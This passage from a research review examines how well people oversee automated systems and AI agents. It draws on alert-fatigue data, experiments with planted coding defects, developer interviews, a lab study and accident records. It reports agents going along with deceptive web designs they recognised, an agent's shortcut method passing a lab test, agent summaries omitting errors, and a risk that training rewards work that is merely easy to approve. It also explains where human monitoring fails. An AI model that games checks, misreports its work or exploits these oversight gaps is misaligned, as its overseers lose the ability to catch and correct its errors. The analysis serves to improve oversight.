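| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences in patients, the inexperienced group did no better after AI than before it. The experienced group's performance did not change significantly at any stage.

The Norwegian study has the stronger design, because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors through every stage. But it does not refute the Polish result. The uncertainty around the experienced group's figure allows for a fall of about five percentage points. The measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In an earlier trial, much of the AI's benefit came from very small adenomas, so a doctor who depended on it might miss those first. And since the AI did not improve the experienced Norwegians' detection, they may never have depended on it much. Loss of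 skill among experts remains a plausible risk, but the direct evidence is mixed.

### From advice to action

In all the advice experiments, nothing happened until the specialist decided. A radiologist who doubted a suggestion could keep looking, and a wrong suggestion did no harm if she ignored it. An approval request works in much the same way, so these results apply to it fairly directly. But when a supervisor monitors an agent that acts without asking, the action goes ahead if she hesitates. A doctor who took a minute to overrule a wrong answer would count as a success in these experiments, but would be too late if the intervention window were nine seconds.

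Another difference is that the dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw the model's, which gave them something to compare it with. A supervisor usually sees the agent's proposed action first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a report from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which even physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. Supervisors of agents may therefore defer more than the dermatologists did.

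As in the cockpit simulations, the planted errors were far more common than a reliable agent's would be, so an attentive doctor had more reason to be suspicious.

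## Field data on repeated warnings and approval requests

The supervisor of a reliable agent may approve hundreds of sound requests before receiving a harmful one. As requests accumulate, people tend to check each one less carefully. Developers call this approval fatigue or confirmation fatigue. The best evidence on it comes from people responding to warnings and requests in their ordinary work.

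### Three causes and their cures

The database administrator may approve her agent's hundredth request with less thought than its first for at least three reasons.

One possible cause is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. The hundredth prompt looks like the other 99, so the supervisor looks at it without noticing the database's address. If habituation is the problem, varying the prompt's appearance or taking a break should help.

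The supervisor may also have learned to expect that requests are sound. After 99 sound ones, she still notices the next but approves it unless something looks badly wrong. A new colour or layout would not change that expectation for long. To change it, the agent would have to stop asking about harmless actions, so that a request became a sign of possible trouble.

The third reason is that reading a request properly means putting down other work and finding her place again afterwards. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and she spends 30 seconds on each, she reads for more than eight hours for every harmful request she receives. That is well worth her time if the harm would destroy the customers' orders, but not if it takes an hour to repair. The solution here is to make requests quicker to judge, or to hold them until she reaches a natural pause.

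Asking less often should help in all three cases, so a study that only reduces the number of requests cannot show which cause was responsible.

### Drug-safety alerts

Doctors have dealt with repeated warnings for longer than programmers have. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the system may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can heed the alert or override it. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of alerts. Override rates have stayed high since then. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts, and cites other recent studies with rates from 91 to 96%.

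A doctor may have a good reason to override an alert, such as knowing that the patient has taken both drugs together for years. Fierce Healthcare describes research in which about half of all overrides were inappropriate, but the share depended heavily on the type of alert. Doctors were right to override 92% of the allergy alerts they dismissed, but only 12% of the kidney alerts they dismissed. A hospital could not detect this difference from its overall override rate alone.

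In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York to study why clinicians override so many alerts. The typical clinician received almost 1,000 drug alerts a year and more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due. Clinicians typically accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

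If habituation were the main cause, clinicians should have accepted each new reminder less often as the months passed. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern. It was for flu vaccination, and acceptance probably fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. This is fairly weak evidence against habituation, since clinicians who see thousands of alerts a year may have stopped noticing alerts in general before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

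The number of alerts per visit mattered more. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting any given reminder, so a clinician who averaged five per visit would accept about half the share accepted by one who averaged three. Clinicians who more often got the same alert for the same patient within a year also accepted a smaller share. The number of patients they saw made no difference, so a heavy workload alone does not explain the overrides.

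Repeated alerts seldom give a clinician new information, so these results better fit an explanation based on learned expectation. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode its later repeats 99.9% of the time. Some of that is consistency, because a doctor who has already judged a combination safe for a patient has little reason to judge it again. Whatever the cause, the software could drop many repeats with little loss.

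Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may accept more because they have less training in pharmacology. If so, the group with more subject expertise overrode alerts more often. But nobody checked whether the overrides were appropriate, so the physicians may have been dismissing useless alerts that the nurse practitioners accepted, or missing real dangers through overconfidence.

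Differences in expertise also make it harder to solve the problem by switching off the alerts that people nearly always override. Van der Sijs, in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found this hard to do across a whole hospital, partly because physicians differ in what they know about drugs. An alert that a heart specialist finds insulting might save a junior doctor's patient. The gain can also be modest. In research that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86% after their hospital removed irrelevant alerts.

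Clinicians also dismiss alerts for interrupting their work. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal." The New York reminders also usually appeared when a clinician opened a chart, so clinicians who dismissed them may have been busy with the task they opened the chart for, rather than habituated or sceptical.

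Hospitals are still looking for a solution to alert fatigue. A recent review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, calls it the central challenge for clinical decision support systems and describes remedies that have worked only at single sites. One remedy is software that learns which alerts each prescriber tends to ignore and suppresses them. This would save time but could also hide alerts that the prescriber was wrong to ignore.

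### Browser warnings and skilled users

Browser warnings make a useful comparison because some types are false alarms far more often than others. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Warnings about malware (harmful software) and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) were nearly always correct. SSL warnings appear when the browser cannot verify a site's identity, which can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection but often means only that the owner misconfigured the site.

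The researchers had no direct measure of technical skill, so they used two rough substitutes, the Linux operating system and each browser's daily test version, both of which tend to attract technical people. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Ordinary version, all systems | Windows | Linux | Daily test version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox malware | 7% | 7% | 18% | 7% |
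| Firefox phishing | 9% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Firefox SSL | 33% | 33% | 59% | 43% |
| Chrome malware | 23% | 24% | 14% | 55% |
| Chrome phishing | 18% | 18% | 31% | 20% |
| Chrome SSL | 70% | 71% | 64% | 74% |

(For Firefox SSL warnings, the first three columns come from a test version released several weeks early, and the Linux figure rests on only 58 warnings.)

Linux users clicked through four of the six warnings more often than Windows users did, and the other two less often. They may have had good reason to ignore Firefox's malware warnings, since little malware targets Linux, but Linux doesn't protect them against phishing. These results suggest that technical skill sometimes makes people more willing to click through warnings, but they don't show that skilled users generally ignore them. The researchers never tested whether their proxies for technical skill identify skilled people.

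The higher figures for SSL warnings are consistent with learned expectation, because those warnings have the most false alarms. In Chrome, people also clicked through the most common SSL error more often (82%) than less common ones such as an expired certificate (57%), and did so faster. About half of those click-throughs took less than 1.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. Habituation would produce the same pattern as learned expectation, so the counts cannot separate the two. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that people's responses to Chrome's malware warnings also depended on their history with the website.

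Part of the gap between the browsers' clickthrough rates comes from how often they showed warnings. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times. In Firefox, that person sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, they see ten warnings and click through nine, a rate of 90%.

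Requiring extra clicks did little to stop people from dismissing browser warnings. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware warning and Firefox required one, yet Chrome users got past more of them. Dismissing an SSL warning in Firefox took three clicks, and 84% of the users who made the first two made the third. People apparently decide once and then click as many times as they have to, so an agent that adds "Are you sure?" to each request may lengthen the interruption without changing the decision.

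All these figures come from volunteers in 2013, and Google Research reports that better designs have since persuaded more people to heed warnings.

### Warnings that change their appearance

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation directly by scanning the brains and tracking the eyes of 15 people as they viewed computer-security warnings on five consecutive days. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, for example by turning red, adding a symbol or jiggling as they appeared.

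As warnings were repeated, activity in the visual areas of people's brains declined and they looked at fewer points in each warning. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over the week. Attention declined more slowly for the warnings that kept changing.

People may still respond correctly to a familiar warning even if they look at it less, so the researchers next ran a three-week field test. They had 102 students install and rate three apps each weekday on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had to refuse any app whose warning listed charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording them at any time or selling their browsing data, and they passed a quiz on these rules before they started.

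| Warning | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Kept changing | 87% | 76% |

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, far fewer than the supervisor of a busy agent would see. Even so, by the third week, those whose warning never changed were installing almost half of the apps they knew they should refuse.

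Nothing bad happened to students who accepted a risky app, and Vance and colleagues concede that the students may have learned that the danger was not real. They argue that this applied equally to both groups, so it cannot explain why the changing warnings worked better. This is a good argument that habituation caused the 21-point difference, but it leaves the other 11 points unexplained, since refusals fell by that much even when the warning kept changing. Refusing an app also interrupted students, who had to go back and choose another. Because the researchers reported only how students treated risky apps, the results do not show whether students had stopped telling risky apps from safe ones or had become more willing to install any app.

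Changing the prompt's appearance seems worthwhile but limited as a way to help supervisors of agents. The test lasted only three weeks, and the researchers had to keep adding variations to keep the prompt novel.

### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

Frequent false alarms do not always make people stop responding. Air traffic control centres use conflict alerts of the kind tested in the simulator. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined the records surrounding 495 of these alerts, 45% of which were false. The share ranged from 28 to 58% between centres. If controllers had learned to disregard the alerts, those at the centres with the most false ones should have ignored more true alerts or reacted to them later. The researchers found no sign of either. (Their companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts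 in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, puts the number of centres at five, so a small effect could have escaped them.)

The most important difference from the drug alerts is probably that controllers were already watching the traffic. They often redirected an aircraft before the alert went off. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* describes the same habit. Controllers in its data did not respond to most alerts, and many alerts were so brief that the controller had already acted or the problem had gone away by itself. Someone who counted only responses would wrongly conclude that controllers were ignoring danger.

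The alerts were also much more informative than most approval requests, because more than half of them were true. Even a true alert can be unnecessary if the controller has already acted. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports are unnecessary when such cases are included, which still leaves more than a third that matter. Responding also takes little extra effort, because keeping aircraft apart is already the controller's job.

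This result is compatible with the simulator experiment in which controllers missed a conflict that their conflict-warning aid failed to report. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when no alert sounds. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, while missed events tend to reduce reliance. The controllers in the simulator relied too much on the aid, while those in the field data kept complying with a system that gave many false alarms. However, Wickens and colleagues found that controllers relied on the system more and complied with it less when a conflict was hard to visualise.

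An administrator who learns about an action only from the approval request has no equivalent of the controller's radar screen. Her requests are also far less likely than the controller's alerts to signal real trouble. Her situation may be closer to that in the West African airspace described in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. Data from centres where at most 58% of alerts were false cannot show how people respond when nearly all of them are.

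### What users of coding agents do

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts and pay less attention to what they approve over time. Anthropic has since added a classifier that can decide for the user. Cursor, which makes a competing agent, reports that its own automatic review now interrupts users in about 7% of chats.

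The 93% figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether people approve more as they go on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer users with more experienced ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

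Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the additional interruptions are a sign that experienced users are still actively monitoring the agent.

People's reasons for interrupting only partly support this. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to carry on alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among these common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

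Users who interrupt an agent because it is slow must have been watching it, but they might still fail to stop a mistake. The drivers who hit a stationary car on the test track were also watching the road. The reasons for interrupting are also pooled across all users, so they can't be used to explain why experienced users interrupt more than beginners.

There are other explanations for the trend. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. Users who have turned approvals off can no longer correct the agent by refusing a request, so corrections that used to count as refusals now count as interruptions. The two trends are also separate averages, so they do not establish that the people who stopped approving actions are the ones who interrupt more.

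The most experienced users probably differed from the typical newcomer from the start, so learning may not be the only difference between them. The study followed people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. The number of sessions measures experience with the tool, so it does not show whether better programmers supervise differently.

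Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The data on drug alerts support this, but monitoring would not necessarily catch more errors. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice an error and interrupt. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, so the same supervision habits might work less well in other fields.

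Agents would make far fewer requests if they asked for approval only for risky actions. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. An agent that recognised every irreversible action and requested approval only for those would make 80 requests per 10,000 actions, few enough for a supervisor to read carefully.

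### What an approval rate can show

Suppose a supervisor receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and approves 93%. The 700 she refuses could include all 10 harmful requests or none of them.

| How she chooses what to refuse | Harmful requests refused, out of 10 | Sound requests refused, out of 9,990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every harmful request | 10 | 690 | 93% |
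| Refuses at random | 0.7 on average | about 699 | 93% |
| Looks for the wrong signs | 0 | 700 | 93% |

If the supervisor refuses requests at random, she has a 48% chance of missing all ten harmful ones. Watching for changes in her approval rate would not help much. If she went from catching every harmful request to approving them all, and treated sound requests as before, the rate would rise only from 93.0% to 93.1%.

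A higher approval rate can be a sign of better oversight. If ten of 10,000 requests were harmful, a supervisor who refused only those ten would approve 99.9%. Calculations for rare events show that a sensible supervisor may refuse many sound requests to catch a few harmful ones. In practice, people also refuse safe actions because they would rather do the job another way.

The rate also depends on what the software asks about, as it did with the two browsers. Claude Code lets users approve some kinds of command permanently. If 5,000 of the sound requests were for routine commands, and the supervisor approved those commands permanently, her approval rate would drop from 93% to 86%, even though she would still refuse the same 700 requests.

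Measuring oversight requires knowing which requests were harmful and how many of those the supervisor refused. Anthropic has collected 52 dangerous actions from its employees' real sessions with Claude Code. Employees refused some of these actions and somebody flagged the others afterwards, but the company has not published how many belong to each group. That split would give a rough idea of how often its employees catch such actions, though it would leave out any that nobody noticed.

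## Studies of people overseeing AI agents

Researchers can plant errors in an agent's work and count how many of them people catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who could program in Python and a coding agent whose mistakes the researchers had chosen in advance.

Each participant completed six short tasks. In each one, they asked the agent to write a function, a small piece of a program that does one job, and the agent put its code straight into the file. They could then read or edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they submitted it. The researchers had warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

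The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks.

One task was to work out each member's total from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. To catch this, a participant had to spot the mistake in the code or test a charge with an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

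The administrator whose agent was deleting orders had a visible sign of the problem, the address in the log. A silent defect leaves no such sign, so a supervisor who doesn't see the mistake in the code has to think of a test that would reveal it.

### Where the errors got through

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result (39%) and handed over the other 43. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each check got.

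| Stage | Cases that reached it | Misses just before it |
|---|---|---|
| The code had a silent defect | 71 | |
| The participant made some check beyond the required ones | 65 | 6 relied on the required checks |
| The check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 checked only in a general way |
| The check exposed the defect | 35 | 5 looked for a different problem |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
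| The participant fixed it | 26 | 4 failed to fix it |

(Participants fixed the other two defects by a different route, such as reading and editing the code directly.)

People made an extra check in all but six cases, so laziness explains few of the misses. More than half of the misses came from general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, which leaves the system that made the mistake to find it.

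People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 missed cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the hardest task, the agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Only one person in 12 caught the error, yet average confidence was 4.1. In the billing task, nine in 12 caught the defect and average confidence was 4.5.

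Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.9 points more thorough on the one they caught.

They also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so the difference does not prove that more time would have helped them catch the defects they missed. When they caught the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, presumably reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful cases from missed ones.

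### Subject expertise and tool experience

Participants rated their own skill in Python, and the better programmers fixed more of the silent defects.

| Python skill | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who often gave agents multi-step jobs were no more thorough or better at fixing defects than people who rarely did. This is the most direct evidence so far that the two kinds of experience have different effects on someone supervising an agent. It is also a reason not to assume that experienced Claude Code users catch more errors just because they interrupt more often.

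These effect sizes are very uncertain. The seven advanced programmers fixed 8 of their 14 silent defects. If they had fixed two fewer, their rate would have been 43%, close to the intermediate group's. With 36 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant. The correlation for Python skill was 0.34, which is barely significant, and a modest benefit from experience with agents could easily have gone undetected. "Advanced" meant only that someone could write complex programs comfortably, and the participants' average age was 25, so the results may not apply to senior engineers.

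In some ways the test was easier than supervising a running agent. Participants moved on only when the checks had passed and they were satisfied, and the wrong code did no harm while they thought about it. Four of the six tasks began with wrong code, which gave them far more reason for suspicion than a reliable agent would. Even so, the advanced programmers let through 43% of the silent defects. But little depended on the result, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been high.

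Weaker programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so an organisation cannot count on them to ask for help when an agent's code is too difficult for them.

### What people learned from failures

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in those tasks to 51% in the next three. They made an extra check about as often (in about 92% of cases before the feedback and 91% after), but their checks exposed the defect more often, and they were better at recognising it when they did.

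This looks like a benefit of failure practice, and the gain was larger than the gap between intermediate and advanced programmers. However, every participant saw the results, so there is no comparison group to show how much practice with the tasks alone would have helped. Some participants also began to suspect the experimenters. One said the results "made me think that there might be a trap". That suspicion is useful in an experiment with planted errors but may not last in a job where most of the code is fine.

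People seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. The tasks also varied in difficulty, although the gap in fix rates remained after an adjustment for that. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

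If it is right, a supervisor whose agent fails visibly once a week will be more alert for the next job and then return to her usual habits. That would also explain why seeing an agent's obvious mistakes does little to prepare people for its subtle ones.

### An experiment in which expertise did not help

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found no advantage for more skilled programmers in judging assertions written by a language model. Assertions are lines of code that raise an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. Some researchers hope that people will review these short rules instead of whole programs. The study tested 86 people, two-thirds of them professional developers, on assertions of which half were wrong.

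One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion did not account for duplicates, so it rejected some correct results when the first list contained an item twice. Only 10% of the people who saw it realised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Overall, participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If a wrong assertion is the signal, these percentages give a *d′* of about 0.6 and a *c* of about 0.3, which means participants were poor at telling correct from wrong assertions and somewhat inclined to accept them. The radiologists reading mammograms at work had a *d′* of about 1.4. Participants also took less time to accept a wrong assertion (97 seconds on average) than to reject one (123 seconds).

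Adding an explanation in plain English did not improve their accuracy. When the explanation left out part of the rule, they were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. Agents routinely leave things out when they summarize their own work, and a supervisor who relies on those summaries may be misled in the same way.

Kaufman and colleagues found that neither programming experience, skill in Python nor use of language models predicted who would judge correctly. *Looks Fine to Me* also found that use of language models was not predictive, but that skill in Python was. It had less than half as many participants, so its result for Python may have been luck. Skill may also help mainly when people can run code and choose their own tests, which was central to the task in *Looks Fine to Me* but not to Kaufman and colleagues' survey about single lines of logic.

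A follow-up in which ten programmers thought aloud suggests that method may matter more than years of experience. When they judged an assertion to be incorrect, they had usually worked through a specific counterexample. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

### The effort of checking

Checking an AI's work also tires people. In *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 60 participants did three Python tasks with and without AI assistance. With AI, they worked faster, made fewer errors and reported a lower workload. But their stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the effort of verifying the AI's output accounted for part of the rise. The researchers estimated that effort from failed runs, the delay before the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switches between activities.

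The study covered a single session with small tasks, so it can't show how a supervisor feels after a month. Its measure also counts pauses as a burden, although people in *Looks Fine to Me* spent less of their time typing when they caught a defect. If a company redesigned its tools to eliminate pauses, supervisors might tire less but also catch fewer defects.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found instead that AI help increased the effort of understanding existing Java code. Without AI, people who knew Java well read the code more efficiently than others did, but AI increased their effort just as much. This result may differ from Fan and colleagues' because the tasks were different. An assistant that writes code saves a programmer work, whereas someone trying to understand code has to read both the code and the AI's explanation.

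Understanding code is becoming a larger part of software engineers' work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which questioned engineers at two points in time, found that their work had shifted from creating code to verifying it. An engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) explained why the work had not become easier: "I need to look through the result line by line."

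### Watching an agent on deceptive web pages

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people who monitored an agent as it used websites, whereas the programmers in the experiments above reviewed finished work. The sites contained dark patterns, designs such as pre-ticked boxes or hidden fees that trick visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. In one test, an agent subscribing to a content creator also agreed to personalised advertising, because a confusing question made this look necessary.

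The researchers first tested six agents on 16 kinds of dark pattern. The agents often failed to recognise a trick, and sometimes recognised it but went along with it to finish the task. Participants then supervised the best agent in a "watch mode" that let them take over at any time and hand control back.

Supervised agents avoided more dark patterns than agents working alone, but some still worked, and the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental workload rose. Most adults have years of experience with websites, yet participants who used the sites without an agent also fell for dark patterns, out of habit or haste. This familiarity prepares people poorly for supervising an agent, because someone who automatically clicks past a ticked box is unlikely to object when an agent does the same.

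### How experienced developers check agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines what people do when no experimenter is telling them to supervise. It draws on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years.

Before the agent started, the developers restricted what it could touch (one kept a list of things it must never delete), agreed a plan with it and divided large jobs into small ones. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely monitored the agent while it worked, probably because small jobs finished quickly. Redirecting an agent that had gone wrong was unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

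Reviewing was hard too. One developer compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Each time the agent fixed a problem, it might also change something else, so the developer had to review everything again. To keep up, the developers used four shortcuts.

| Shortcut | When it lets an error through |
|---|---|
| Judge the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof | The tests do not cover the error |
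| Skim the code and the agent's summary | The error looks ordinary, or the summary omits it |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer cannot tell that the code is wrong |

The second shortcut fails on the kind of error that Dissanayake and colleagues planted. The fourth removes the advantage of being an expert. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, which helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

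The developers did not always use these shortcuts. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Checking less when an error would do little harm is reasonable, as the model of how often to check an agent also implies. Interviews cannot show how many errors each shortcut lets through, or whether the developers described their habits accurately. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers' habits may not suit agents that work alone for hours.

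### The right answer by the wrong method

Scientists also need to know how an agent reached its result, because a correct result is not enough if the method was unsound. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory testing coding agents on its everyday tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's test and the scientists thought the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given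 a badly wrong answer.

Expertise did give the scientists some very quick checks. In another task, the agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the two front legs. The researcher knew that a walking fly moves these legs alternately, so lines that did not alternate would mean something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

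But the graph could not show every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label shifts by one frame of video, but the program still runs without errors and the graph still looks right.

Scientists could prevent some of these errors by specifying the method in advance, but only the errors they anticipate. The team debated how much detail to give, because an agent with sparse instructions may choose a bad method, while writing out every step removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

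Reading the full record afterwards is slow. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading, and the answer was one line long. The laboratory cases show how experts can miss errors, but they come from one team and do not show how often this happens.

### Whether agents make their supervisors worse

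Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising erodes the abilities it requires, and they put much of the blame on the way companies build and deploy agents, which gives supervisors little help in finding what matters. Passi is an author of this paper, the developer interviews and the laboratory report, so the three are not independent sources.

The evidence is strongest for the claim about design. Tang and colleagues found that supervising an agent narrowed people's attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, checks that passed reassured programmers when they should have kept looking. *When Help Hurts* offers some evidence that verifying an AI's work contributes to fatigue within a single session.

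None of these studies followed people for long enough to measure a loss of skill. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but that is only an impression. In the study of 36 people, frequent users of agents did not catch fewer silent defects than other participants. This suggests that using agents doesn't seriously weaken people's ability to check them, although a study that small could have missed a moderate effect. Participants got better at catching defects during the session once they had seen their results. Supervising an agent may therefore build skill if people find out what they missed, which in ordinary work they often don't.

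Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approval, so if tired supervisors approve whatever reads well, training could teach agents to produce work that is easy to approve, whether or not it is correct. No experiment here tested this, but approval would be a poor guide for training if supervisors behaved like the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, who handed over 61% of the silently defective code, usually with high confidence.

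## Accident investigations and AI incident records

Accident investigators usually learn only of errors that did harm, whereas experimenters know about every error because they planted it. But investigators can often reconstruct a real failure in detail and find the step at which the supervisor lost the chance to prevent it. The time supervisors had to intervene ranged from a fraction of a second to more than an hour.

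### A Patriot crew with a minute to decide

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so it appeared to be attacking the battery. The crew sent an electronic request for identification, got no answer, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

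The crew were watching the screen and acted in time, but they misunderstood what they saw. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the aircraft had been a missile, waiting could have killed them.

The crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. They knew their subject but had little practice in dealing with failures. They also saw less of the wider air picture than they should have, because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

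The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust the software. It also indicated how many opportunities for error there had been, which accident reports often leave out. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate could produce a few fatal mistakes.

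### Knight Capital's unread emails

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new order-routing software on seven servers but missed an eighth, which still contained a disused function called Power Peg. When the market opened, customers' orders activated Power Peg, which kept sending new orders to the market. In trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made about four million trades.

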